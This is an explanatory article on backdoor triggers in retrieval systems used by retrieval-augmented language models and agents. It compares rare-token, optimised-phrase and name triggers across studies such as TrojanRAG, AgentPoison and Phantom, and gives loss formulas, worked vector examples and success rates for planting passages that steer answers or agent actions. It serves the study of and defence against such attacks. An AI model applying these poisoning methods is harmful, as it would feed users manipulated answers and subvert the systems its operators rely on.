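# Natural and Rare-Token Triggers in Retrieval Backdoors

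## How a retrieval backdoor works and what a trigger does

A retrieval backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a search system. When a query contains a certain feature, called the trigger, the system returns passages the attacker chose; otherwise it returns the results its owner expects. The idea comes from earlier research on text classifiers, where a trigger in the input could make the classifier assign a label the attacker chose.

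Backdoors in search matter more now that language models answer from search results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever fetches passages that a language model uses to write its answer. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Software splits the documents into chunks and stores each chunk as a vector, a list of numbers. The retriever turns the query into a vector too and fetches the chunks that match it best. The system usually adds those chunks to the language model's prompt. An attacker who controls what the retriever fetches can therefore influence the answer without changing the language model.

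Without using a trigger, an attacker can more simply plant a passage that comes up for every query, which the operator is likely to notice, or one that comes up for a single question. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *BadRAG* that a passage planted for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" will fail when a user asks who holds the position of CEO at OpenAI. That is probably too strong, since retrievers are designed partly to match rewordings, but such a passage is still tied to one question. A trigger lets the attacker target every future query that shares some feature, whatever else the query contains, which is broader than one question but narrower than all queries. Triggered attacks belong to a larger group aimed at queries or records that the attacker cannot know in advance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, selected 64 attack papers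 from the six years to April 2026, and 31 of them were in this group.

### From query to passage

Older search methods match words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the limits of this with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a passage about the actor who portrayed the villain Sauron, which a word-matching system has trouble finding because "bad guy" and "villain" share no words. A dense retriever compares vectors instead, and training can give the two expressions similar vectors.

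Suppose the query has the vector (2, 1, 0) and the collection holds three passages. Each passage's score is the dot product of its vector with the query's, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results.

| Passage | Vector | Score against (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The actor who played the villain Sauron | (2, 2, 0) | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 |
| Where the trilogy was filmed | (2, 0, 0) | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 |
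| An advertisement for a skirt | (0, 0, 3) | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

A retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. With k = 1 it returns the villain passage, and with k = 2 it also returns the one about filming, but not the advertisement. Real vectors are much longer, and a single number in them seldom has an identifiable meaning. The 2020 system of Karpukhin and colleagues used 768 numbers per text and searched about 21 million Wikipedia passages, typically for the best 20 to 100. It had two encoders (neural networks that turn text into vectors), one for questions and one for passages, so it could compute all the passage vectors in advance.

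When a user enters a query, only the query vector is new, so a trigger can change the results only by shifting that vector. The attack works if the shift moves the query toward one of the attacker's passages and that passage outscores the legitimate ones nearby.

### Teaching a retriever the trigger

Encoders learn from pairs, each made of a query and a passage that answers it. For every pair, the training program also draws some passages that do not answer the query, the negatives, and computes a loss:

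$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,\,p^{+})}}{e^{s(q,\,p^{+})} + \sum_{j} e^{s(q,\,p_{j}^{-})}}$$

Here s is the score from the table, q the query, p⁺ the matching passage and each p⁻ a negative. Contrastive training adjusts the encoders to lower the loss, which pulls the matching passage closer to the query and pushes the negatives away. With the scores in the table, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A badly trained encoder might score the villain passage 1, the filming passage 2 and the advertisement 0, which would make the fraction 0.24 and the loss 1.41.

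Contrastive learning is still the standard way to train dense retrievers. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a report on a family of Nvidia retrievers, describes it as typical and gives the same formula with an added "temperature" that scales the scores.

The formula has no term for meaning, so the loss falls whenever the encoders learn a feature that separates matching pairs from negatives, and a trigger can serve as that feature as well as a subject can. Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, added training pairs that matched queries about a chosen topic with one planted passage, and the retriever learned this match along with the legitimate ones. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, did much the same with queries containing an added token or stock phrase. In the small example, such training might leave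 the plain question at (2, 1, 0) and move the same question with the trigger to (2, 1, 3). The skirt advertisement, which still scores 0 for the plain question, then scores 9 for the triggered one and ranks first, ahead of the villain passage at 6.

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe a subtler attack in *Whispers in Grammars*. They kept every training pair correctly matched, so checking the pairs for wrong matches would find none. In some of the pairs, they put grammatical mistakes into both the query and the passage. Many of the negative passages had no mistakes, so the model learned to treat mistakes on both sides as a sign of a match. After this training, a query with a mistake retrieves passages with mistakes, even on unrelated subjects, and the attacker puts mistakes in the planted passages so that they are retrieved.

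All of these produce a backdoored retriever, one whose weights (the numbers learned in training) respond to a trigger. The attacker has to get the victim to train on poisoned data or to adopt a model that is already backdoored. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), the attacker publishes a ready-made retriever that favours a document already in the victim's collection, so the attacker doesn't need to plant a passage.

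### Writing a passage for an unmodified retriever

The other route does not modify the retriever. An ordinary encoder already shifts the query vector when a distinctive name appears in the query, and the attacker writes a passage whose vector lies in the direction of that shift. If adding a basketball player's name moves the example question from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 1), a passage at (0, 0, 7) scores 7 with the name, enough to beat the villain passage, and 0 without it. If the name had moved the third number only to 0.1, the same passage would have scored 0.7 and lost badly. The choice of trigger matters a great deal on this route because the attacker cannot make the encoder respond more strongly to it.

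The attacker also can't choose the passage's vector directly, because the passage has to consist of actual tokens (words or pieces of words). Instead, a program searches for tokens that give the passage a vector in the right place. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) appended the trigger to each of a set of unrelated questions, then searched for wording that raised the passage's similarity to the questions with the trigger and lowered its similarity to the questions without it. The search was necessary because a passage that merely repeated the trigger never reached the top k. Xue and colleagues did this by reversing the roles in the contrastive formula. The passage takes the place of the query, a triggered query serves as the match, and plain queries serve as the negatives. The program adjusts the passage while the encoders stay fixed, which produces a trigger-optimised passage.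 Both methods need the retriever's weights, but these are often easy to get because many systems use freely downloadable retrievers.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also leaves the retriever unchanged, but finds the trigger by automated search. The goal is a phrase that moves any query containing it into a region of the vector space far from ordinary queries, where the planted records have little competition.

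### Comparing results across the two routes

On either route, a trigger is useful to an attacker only if it ends up shifting the query vector in roughly the same direction whatever the rest of the query says. The route also doesn't affect how often people type a given name or how odd a string looks in a query log. Experiments on both routes are therefore relevant to which trigger an attacker would choose.

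The two attacks differ in how often they succeed. Training can make a retriever's output depend strongly on a wrong verb form that barely affects an ordinary retriever, whereas a crafted passage can only exploit the shift that the error already causes. Clop and Teglia tried both attacks with the same retriever model and the same topics. For nutrition queries over a medical collection, a planted passage ranked first 14% of the time with the unmodified retriever and 97% of the time with the backdoored one. They did not test the strongest possible attack on the unmodified retriever, since they had ChatGPT write topical passages and did not optimise them against the retriever's weights. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), a study of code search, likewise reports success rates up to 15 times higher for a backdoored retriever than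 for baseline poisoning.

The experiments also differ in how many passages the attacker plants (one in *Phantom*, 10,000 in *Whispers in Grammars*) and in how many results they count. If an everyday word works better as a trigger in a backdoored retriever than a name does with a crafted passage, the whole difference may come from the method of attack rather than the trigger.

### Kinds of trigger

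A rare-token trigger is a string that ordinary queries almost never contain, such as "cf". A natural trigger is something users produce unprompted. Optimised phrases like those in *AgentPoison* can read smoothly, but users have no particular reason to type them, so in practice they behave like rare tokens.

| Kind of trigger | Example query | Who puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | "Where will the 33rd Olympic Games be held? cf" | The attacker |
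| Optimised phrase | An instruction to a driving agent, with a machine-selected phrase inserted | The attacker |
| Name | "How many titles has LeBron James won?" | The user |
| Topic | "Analyze Trump's immigration policy" | The user |
| Everyday word | "Who is the author of *Emma*?" | The user |
| Grammatical mistake | "How tall is the actors who plays Hagrid during Harry Potter?" | The user |
| Phrasing | "Can you tell me where the 33rd Olympic Games will be held?" | The user |

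The distinction between name triggers and topic triggers is loose. Xue and colleagues define a topic by keywords, among them "Trump", "Red States" and "Pro-Life", so the question in the table sets off the backdoor but the same question about Biden does not. Nutrition, one of the topics that Clop and Teglia chose, has no defining keyword, so the retriever has to identify the subject from whatever words the user chooses.

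The attacks differ more clearly in the last column of the table than in the wording of their triggers. A trigger such as "cf" does nothing until someone puts it into a query. The attacker can type it themselves, and Cheng and colleagues imagine an attacker who does this to obtain false statements and then spreads them. To get the trigger into other people's queries, the attacker needs a way to alter what they send.

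Natural triggers need no such access, because victims include them in their own queries. Chaudhari and colleagues have their attacker choose the name of a person, brand or company because users are likely to mention it. Users also write stock phrases such as "Can you tell me" without prompting, though an attacker could circulate ready-made instructions that contain the chosen phrase. Long and colleagues point out that a trigger that occurs too often exposes the backdoor, because the planted passages then appear throughout the results.

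### Four measures

The hit rate is the share of triggered queries whose top k results include at least one of the attacker's passages. Most papers call it the attack success rate. It means little without k, since a longer list of results can only add hits. It also doesn't measure the effect on the final answer, because a language model may ignore the passage it receives. In *AgentPoison*, planted records were retrieved for 82% of triggered queries, but the whole attack succeeded in 63%.

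The false activation rate is the same measure for queries without the trigger. An attacker wants it to be low, but it should be compared with a baseline because a planted passage may be relevant to some queries without the trigger. In one test by Long and colleagues, the backdoored retriever and one they had trained on clean data each returned a planted passage in the top five for 0.53% of error-free questions.

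Natural frequency is the share of ordinary users' queries that contain the trigger. One can measure it from a query log without a retriever, and it varies between services. For example, questions about nutrition are common on a recipe site but rare in a legal database.

Accidental activation occurs when an ordinary user sets off the backdoor by typing the trigger without knowing that it is one. People also use "accidental" for false activation, in which the backdoor fires with no trigger present, but that has a different cause. Xu, Hua and Xiao took 90 unmodified questions that already contained the word "author" and found that the backdoor spoiled the answers. This is accidental activation, and it depends on how people write. In a separate test, the attacker's chosen document also appeared in searches for 1.8% to 2.7% of clean questions. If the trigger is truly absent from those questions,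 the cause lies in the retriever, and the attacker gains only a greater risk of discovery. Anyone who labels questions clean without first removing those that contain the trigger will count accidental activations as false ones, and the backdoor will look less selective than it is.

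## Rare tokens and optimised phrases: from text classifiers to TrojanRAG and AgentPoison

Rare-token triggers come from research on text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) used five strings as triggers: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". TrojanRAG (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used three of them. Researchers chose such strings for reasons related to how people train and share classifiers, and only some of those reasons apply to retrievers.

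### Why classifier attacks used rare tokens

In the attack that Kurita and colleagues studied, the attacker publishes a language model, and the victim downloads it and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on their own data. The backdoor has to survive fine-tuning, which the attacker does not control. A common word such as "the" would make a poor trigger because it would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts, exposing the attack, and because it would appear so often in the victim's data that fine-tuning would overwrite the backdoor. Each of the five strings occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books, so they largely avoid both problems.

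Rarity also made the backdoor easier to build. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token, and fine-tuning barely changes the embeddings of tokens that are missing from the data. Kurita and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the five strings with the average embedding of ten words typical of the category they wanted, which for positive reviews would be words like "great" and "amazing". The victim's fine-tuning should then leave the replaced embeddings almost unchanged.

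The attack's success rate was the share of texts that the trigger moved into the attacker's category. In short film reviews, one inserted string made the model classify every negative review as positive, wherever the string stood in the sentence. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger was 92.3%, against 92.9% for a clean model. In spam emails, which averaged 328 words, even 30 inserted strings got only 58% past the filter, probably because spam contains so many other strong signs of what it is. The rest of a text can outweigh a trigger, which suggests that short texts such as search queries are a favourable place for one. When the victim fine-tuned the model at a higher learning rate, success on film reviews fell from 100% to 65%.

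Kurita and colleagues also tried the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb, Splunk and Nvidia. These flipped 100% of the reviews too, and the model classified 92% of clean reviews correctly. So a trigger doesn't have to be nonsense. But film reviews hardly ever mention Splunk, and the names were probably about as rare in that data as "cf". The experiment therefore doesn't show that a common word would have worked.

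Later work confirmed that rare strings are effective but conspicuous. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) compared them with attacks that substitute words or change the sentence structure. Rare strings had the highest success rates overall but made the text less fluent. Kurita and colleagues had already shown how a defender could exploit the triggers' rarity. They inserted every word in the vocabulary into sample texts and plotted how often each one changed the predicted category against how common it was. The triggers stood apart from other rare words for reviews and toxic comments, but less clearly for spam, because they worked less well there.

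### Hiding a trigger and keeping it from misfiring

In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) objected that both people and software can easily spot strings like "bb" and "cf". Two of their requirements for a better trigger conflict. A trigger should not be a low-frequency word, because a human reader would notice it, but it should also overlap little with clean data, because otherwise the backdoor interferes with the model's normal work. In retrieval terms, a trigger with a higher natural frequency is less visible but causes more accidental activations, because it also appears in texts the attacker never touched.

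One of their own triggers partly avoids this conflict. It uses zero-width characters, which are extremely rare and invisible to readers, and which a model processes as unknown words. The trigger succeeded 99.3% to 100% of the time on three sets of reviews, although software that checks for unusual characters would find it.

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proposed measuring separately how easily a defender detects the trigger and how often the trigger, or only part of it, activates the backdoor when it should not. Activation by part of a trigger matters for longer triggers. If the trigger is a whole sentence, the model may learn to respond to a single word in it, and that word may be common.

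Their attack addresses this by using several trigger words and activating only when all of them are present. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) explains that the attacker trains the model on poisoned examples containing the full set of words and on correctly labelled examples with one word missing, so the model learns to ignore incomplete sets. Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, retested the attack with the words "sunrise marble whisper". These are ordinary words that almost never occur together, so the trigger is rare without containing an odd-looking string. The attack was still not hard to detect. After a set of defences removed the poisoned training examples they detected, success fell from 99% to between 20.5% and 31.2%, depending on the model and the task.

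*SteganoBackdoor* also has the most direct test of rarity. Xue, Zhang and Xie took 20 triggers, including character names, brands and stock phrases from peer review, and scored each by how common it is in English. They then built backdoors with three methods, using 50 poisoned examples for each backdoor. The trigger's rarity made little difference to how often the backdoor worked before filtering. But with the two older methods, fewer poisoned examples got past the defences when the trigger was rarer, and success after filtering dropped sharply. Their own method mostly removed this disadvantage because it rewrites the poisoned sentences until they no longer contain the trigger. With "James Bond" as the trigger, one older method's success rate fell from 97.3% before filtering to 14.6% after it, while the new method's fell from 93.5% to 88.1%.

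These results apply to "cf" only indirectly, since all 20 triggers were meaningful names and phrases. The defences also examined training data. An attacker who publishes a finished retriever does not have to get poisoned examples past a victim's filter, so the penalty on rare triggers may not apply to that attacker.

Meaningful triggers had a different weakness in the same experiments. With an older poisoning method, "dear reviewers" succeeded more than 99% of the time when the attacker wanted the label "offensive", but only 58.3% of the time for "non-offensive". Names such as "James Bond" worked about equally well with either label. A phrase's associations can help or hinder the attacker. A string like "cf" has few associations, which may be an advantage that the rarity scores do not measure.

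### TrojanRAG: rare strings and stock phrases in one kind of retriever

Cheng and colleagues applied these triggers to retrieval and tested them beside phrases that people ordinarily use, in three scenarios. In the first, the attacker types the trigger, so they chose strings that nobody else would use, such as "cf", "mn" and "tq". They expected such strings to preserve the backdoor if someone later trained the retriever on clean data, as Kurita and colleagues had also argued. In the second, ordinary users set off the backdoor, so the triggers are common openings such as "Can you tell me" and "I'd like to know". In the third, either kind of trigger retrieves passages meant to make a language model comply with a harmful request.

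Each trigger had its own target. In their examples, "cf" goes with questions that ask who and leads to the answer "Jordan", "mn" goes with questions that ask when and leads to "2024", and "tq" goes with questions that ask where and leads to "China". Three phrases divide up the questions in the same way. In outline, the training adds up one loss for ordinary retrieval and one for each trigger:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{clean}} + \sum_{i} L_{\text{trigger } i}$$

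Each term is a contrastive loss of the kind described earlier. The clean term pairs ordinary questions with their correct passages, and each trigger term pairs questions containing that trigger with planted passages. Cheng and colleagues wanted the backdoors to be independent, and their plots of the query vectors show a separate cluster for each trigger, away from the clean questions.

TrojanRAG poisoned a small share of the data in its question-answering tests. For Natural Questions, a standard set of real search-engine questions, it used 1,200 triggered questions alongside about 58,000 clean ones and planted 6,000 passages in a collection of 5.2 million. In its tests of bias and harmful requests, however, half of the training queries contained a trigger.

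For each triggered question, GPT-4 wrote several passages to plant, all on the question's subject and supporting the attacker's answer. For a question about the next Olympic Games, the planted passages were about the Olympic Games in China. The trigger only had to make the retriever rank these above legitimate passages on the same subject, which is much easier than making it retrieve something unrelated, such as an advertisement for a skirt.

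Cheng and colleagues plot their retrieval results as curves and give numbers for the final answers. On the curves, the first result is usually a planted passage, and the share of planted passages among the results falls as k increases. The table below averages their answer scores over four language models, with k = 5. The first two numeric columns give the percentage of triggered questions whose answer contained the attacker's target. The other three give the percentage of questions without a trigger that were answered correctly.

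| Task | Attack, rare string | Attack, phrase | Clean questions, no backdoor | Clean questions, rare-string backdoor | Clean questions, phrase backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 85 | 87 | 44 | 41 | 44 |
| WebQuestions | 75 | 86 | 37 | 37 | 34 |
| HotpotQA | 76 | 64 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| MS MARCO | 76 | 75 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 97 | 98 | 92 | 91 | 91 |
| News topics (AG News) | 84 | 75 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

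Over all six tasks, the rare strings average 82% and the phrases 81%. The phrases did clearly worse with all four language models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Their lead on WebQuestions is less certain, because all four scores behind that 86% are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that Cheng and colleagues tested only 30 questions. Neither kind of trigger reduced clean accuracy much, and the largest average loss was about three points.

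Cheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger under unequal conditions. They inserted the rare string three times into each query and also into the matching passages, so the retriever could learn to match the string with itself. They inserted the phrase "Can you tell me" once, but it is four words long, so the amount of added text was similar. The conditions probably still favoured the rare strings, which makes the near-equal averages more notable. A backdoored retriever can apparently learn an everyday phrase about as well as a nonsense string.

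The clean scores are only limited evidence of stealth. Most benchmark questions start with "who", "when" or "where", so few would contain the phrase "Can you tell me" by chance. On a service whose users often write that phrase, the backdoor would fire frequently. Accuracy on clean questions also measures false activation only indirectly.

Another result makes a direct measurement seem more necessary. Cheng and colleagues found that their retrievers also responded to triggers that weren't used in training. They present this as an advantage, because the attacker can choose new triggers later. On the measure Yang and colleagues proposed, it would count against the attack, since a backdoor that responds to untrained strings can fire when the attacker doesn't want it to. The result may also mean that the planted passages ranked highly partly because of their subject, and that the trigger contributed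 less than the success rates suggest.

In the third scenario, the share of answers that reproduced the harmful content ranged from 15% to 61% across the five language models given the passages when the triggers were rare strings, and from 9% to 69% when they were phrases. These ranges overlap so much that the choice of trigger seems to have mattered less than the choice of model.

### AgentPoison: searching for a phrase that moves the query

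TrojanRAG depends on training the retriever to respond to triggers such as "cf", which an attacker without access to the retriever cannot do. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for phrases to which an existing retriever already reacts strongly. It targets agents in which a language model carries out tasks and a retriever supplies records of earlier tasks as examples. Each record pairs a request with what the agent did. The attacker plants a record by adding the trigger to an ordinary request and pairing it with a harmful action.

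The retriever compares a new request with the stored ones by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Suppose a new request and an ordinary stored request both have the vector (3, 1, 0), and the attacker builds a planted record from a different request, whose vector is (1, 3, 0). If the trigger adds the same amount to the third number of both the new request and the planted record, whether the two become close depends on the size of that amount.

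| Shift caused by the trigger | Similarity to the ordinary record | Similarity to the planted record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

When the trigger shifts the query's embedding far enough to outweigh the subject of the request, the retriever ranks a planted record first, even though that record came from a different request. After a small shift, the subject still decides the ranking and the ordinary record comes first. *AgentPoison* therefore searches for a trigger that moves queries into an empty region of the vector space, where a handful of planted records can match every triggered query.

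The search minimises two quantities. For a trigger t, a set Q of sample queries q and an encoder E,

$$L_{\text{uni}}(t) = -\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q \in Q} \lVert E(q \oplus t) - c_n \rVert$$

$$L_{\text{cpt}}(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \lVert E(q \oplus t) - \bar{E}(t) \rVert$$

Here q ⊕ t is the query with the trigger inserted, c₁ to c_N are the centres of N clusters of ordinary records, and Ē(t) is the average vector of the triggered queries. The first term, the uniqueness loss, falls as triggered queries move away from the ordinary clusters, and the second, the compactness loss, falls as triggered queries move closer to one another. Starting from a phrase related to the agent's task, the program replaces one token at a time and keeps changes that lower the sum of the two losses. It also requires the phrase to stay reasonably fluent and to steer the agent toward the harmful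 action.

Removing either the compactness loss or the uniqueness loss lowered retrieval success. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, the rate was 65.5% with the full method, 38.6% without the compactness loss and 25.5% without the uniqueness loss. The three versions ranked in the same order for a driving agent and for one that handles medical records.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues count a retrieval as successful only if every record the agent receives is a planted one. That is stricter than the hit rate, which must have been at least as high. The overall average also hides wide differences between agents:

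| Agent | Records in the database | Planted records | Trigger length in tokens | Retrieval success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 6 | 78–84% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 5 | 58–67% |
| Medical records | 700 | 2 | 2 | 97–100% |

The attack seems to need very little material. On average, retrieval succeeded 62% of the time with one planted record and a four-token trigger, and 79% of the time with 32 planted records and a one-token trigger. These results do not show that one record and a one-token trigger would be enough together.

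Removing the fluency requirement changed retrieval success by no more than 3.5 points. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. For the driving agent, triggered queries had an average perplexity of 14.8 with the requirement and 36.6 without it. The lower perplexity could help the trigger pass perplexity filters. For the medical agent, the average was 505 even with the requirement, so the method does not always produce fluent text.

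Unlike a string such as "cf", a phrase with some meaning may survive rewording. Rephrasing the trigger for the driving agent lowered retrieval success from 80% to 66%, while inserting three random letters into the trigger lowered it to 46.9%. Under query rewriting, in which a language model rephrases the whole query, the complete attack still succeeded 50% of the time for the driving agent and 62% for the question-answering agent.

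All of these figures come from queries that already contain the trigger. The attacker in *AgentPoison* can add records to the database and inspect the encoder but, as with "cf", still needs a way to get the phrase into other people's requests, such as a compromised app or a template that users copy. An attacker who can do this could often change the requests more directly, so this requirement limits the attack more than the success rates reflect.

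Memory poisoning does not always need a trigger of this kind. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memories, the attacker does not need to tamper with users' queries. The poison arrives in a tool result during one task, and the agent may store it in memory and retrieve it in later tasks. However, the attacker cannot precisely control when this happens.

### How little a meaningless token moves a query

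*AgentPoison* works because its search finds tokens with unusually large effects. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an unoptimised token, an emoji at the end of the query. The emoji triggered a backdoor in the language model that writes the answer. They wanted it not to affect retrieval, so they compared queries with and without it in collections of medical conversations, company emails and computer code. The average similarity between the two versions was above 0.998 in all three. Between 80.5% and 86.4% of the queries kept the same top three documents, and most of the rest had only one document replaced.

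An attacker could do little with such a shift. If all vectors have length 1, a similarity of 0.998 means that the two query vectors are about 0.063 apart. No document's score can change by more than that, and the gap between two documents' scores can change by at most twice as much. An emoji can swap documents that were nearly tied, which is probably what happened in the 14% to 20% of queries whose results changed, but it can't make a planted passage about another subject outrank a good answer unless their scores were already close.

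The retriever has to be trained before such a token becomes useful. *RAGLeak* used the retriever bge-large-en-v1.5. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng and colleagues found that poisoned training gave the same retriever a strong backdoor with triggers such as "cf". The two studies used different tokens, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the training creates nearly all of the effect. The *RAGLeak* experiments with language models suggest the same, since three different emojis worked about equally well after training.

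The amount of training needed depends on how far the trigger has to move the query vector to reach the planted passage. In TrojanRAG, the planted passages dealt with the same subjects as the questions, so a moderate shift could be enough, and a poisoned share of about 2% sufficed for Natural Questions. For a passage on an unrelated subject, the retriever would have to learn a larger shift. Neither study tracked how the query vector moved during poisoned training, so they do not show how quickly a token that had little effect on retrieval comes to control it.

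A rare trigger should be easier for the retriever to learn. Clean training pairs almost never contain "cf", so they do little to counteract the association learned from the poisoned pairs. A phrase like "Can you tell me" can also occur in clean pairs, and each of those trains the retriever to match the query with its proper passage. TrojanRAG's phrases still did well, but its clean questions seem to have contained few such openings. Training a retriever on the conversational queries people send to chatbots would be a harder test for the phrases and would probably make little difference to "cf".

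## Names of people, brands and companies as triggers: Phantom

Users include names such as "LeBron James" in their own queries, unlike "cf" or an optimised phrase. In *Phantom* (2024), Chaudhari and colleagues used names as triggers against unmodified retrievers. They planted a single document that the retriever was meant to return for every query containing the chosen name and no others. One part of the document serves only to get it retrieved, and the rest contains instructions for the language model.

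### What the search minimises

The search compares unrelated questions with copies that have the name added at the end. For questions q₁ to qₙ, a name t and a planted passage p, it tries to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(q_i,\, p) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(q_i \oplus t,\, p)$$

The first term is the passage's average similarity to the plain questions, and the second is its average similarity to the same questions with the name. When the score s is a dot product, the loss simplifies to

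$$L(p) = -\,E(p)\cdot\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(E(q_i \oplus t) - E(q_i)\bigr)$$

Here E is the encoder and δ is the average shift the name causes. The subjects of the questions largely cancel out, so the search looks for a passage whose vector is long and points along δ.

A low loss does not guarantee a working backdoor. In the earlier example, a basketball player's name moved the question from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 1), so δ is (0, 0, 1). The best legitimate passage scores 6 with or without the name. With k = 1, three possible planted passages would do the following:

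| Passage vector | Loss | Score without the name | Score with the name | When the retriever returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | −3 | 0 | 3 | Never |
| (0, 0, 7) | −7 | 0 | 7 | Only with the name |
| (4, 0, 7) | −7 | 8 | 15 | With and without the name |

The last two passages have the same loss, but only one is selective. The loss measures a difference between scores, so it doesn't directly limit how well the passage does on ordinary questions, and it doesn't depend on the competing passages. Researchers have to check both by experiment. Chaudhari and colleagues measured how often the retriever missed the planted document when the name was present, but this metric doesn't count false activations.

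A document that only repeated "Xbox", "LeBron James" or "Netflix" never reached the top five, and Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that a retriever responds more to the overall meaning of a query than to one word in it. Repetition works much better when the attacker knows the whole question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a study of planted instructions, mainly compares against an attack that copies the target question into the passage, which earlier work had found about as effective as optimisation with access to the model's weights. Copying works better than repeating a name because the full question matches the entire query vector, while the name matches only a part that genuine passages about, for example, LeBron James also match.

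The optimised text also had to be fairly long. For "Xbox", the retriever returned the document for 18% of queries when the search could adjust 32 tokens, 44% with 64, 96% with 128 and 100% with 256.

### Hit rates for thirteen triggers

The main experiments used MS MARCO, a collection of more than 8 million passages with about a million real search queries, and a freely downloadable retriever called Contriever. Most of the triggers were well-known brands and celebrities, whose reputations a false answer could damage. The table gives hit rates with k = 5, converted from the published failure rates. Paired figures come from two tests with different planted instructions.

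| Trigger | Collection | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | MS MARCO | 100% |
| Marilyn Monroe | MS MARCO | 100% |
| Netflix | MS MARCO | 97% |
| BMW | MS MARCO | 97% |
| LeBron James | MS MARCO | 96% |
| iPhone | MS MARCO | 91% |
| Amazon | MS MARCO | 91% |
| Xbox | MS MARCO | 89% |
| NFL | Natural Questions | 93%, 100% |
| Olympics | Natural Questions | 83%, 87% |
| Disney | HotpotQA | 96%, 92% |
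| Basketball | HotpotQA | 97%, 89% |
| Credit | Company emails | Demonstration only |

"Basketball" and "credit" are ordinary words, so the list is not purely one of names.

The test queries make these results more convincing. During the search, Chaudhari and colleagues added the name to unrelated questions, which produced text that nobody would type. For testing, they used real queries that already contained the name. The document therefore worked on natural questions about the name even though the search had used only artificial ones.

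The samples were small, usually 25 queries in each of three runs. With 75 queries per run, the hit rates for "iPhone", "Netflix" and "Xbox" were 93%, 94% and 88%, close to the original figures. But "Xbox" also scored 96% and 99% in other tests with slightly different settings, so the ranking of names in the table means little. Raising k from 3 to 10 increased the hit rate only modestly, from 95% to 97% for "LeBron James" and from 84% to 93% for "Xbox".

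Retrieval usually led to the answer the attacker wanted. When the planted document contained an instruction to disparage Amazon, LeBron James or Xbox, 80% to 96% of the answers did so, compared with none without the attack. Refusals are weaker evidence, because some models often refused even without the attack. Gemma-2B, a small model, refused 52% of the iPhone questions before the attack and 93% after it, although the retriever had returned the planted document for only 91%.

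### The same names in other retrievers

Contriever was easy to attack. Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the search for three of the names on two other retrievers, DPR (Karpukhin et al., 2020) and a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO.

| Trigger | Contriever | Contriever trained on MS MARCO | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 96% | 93% | 38% |
| Netflix | 97% | 60% | 71% |
| Xbox | 89% | 52% | 63% |
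| Average | 94% | 68% | 57% |

The average fell by a quarter on one retriever and by more than a third on the other, even though the DPR passages had 256 optimised tokens and those for the other two retrievers had 128. The order of the names also changed. "LeBron James" was the best of the three on the retrained Contriever and the worst on DPR, so how well a name works as a trigger depends on the retriever.

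A planted document also has to be optimised for the retriever it targets. A document the attackers optimised for the original Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time on the retrained version, and never on DPR or ANCE, another dense retriever. Changing the collection mattered much less. A document optimised with MS MARCO queries reached the top five for every test query on Natural Questions. This fits the formula, in which the shift δ depends on the encoder and the questions but not on the stored passages.

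### Predicting which names will work

An appendix to *Phantom* asks whether an attacker could tell in advance that a name will work. The planted passage needs a vector v that beats the competition for every query containing the name and loses for every other query. Let c(q) be the score of the lowest-ranked passage that the retriever would otherwise return for query q. The conditions are

$$E(q)\cdot v > c(q)\ \text{ for queries with the name}, \qquad E(q)\cdot v < c(q)\ \text{ for all others}$$

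If c(q) were the same for every query, these conditions would mean that a flat boundary separates the two groups of query vectors. A name would then be usable if it moved the vectors of queries containing it far enough for such a boundary to separate them from the rest.

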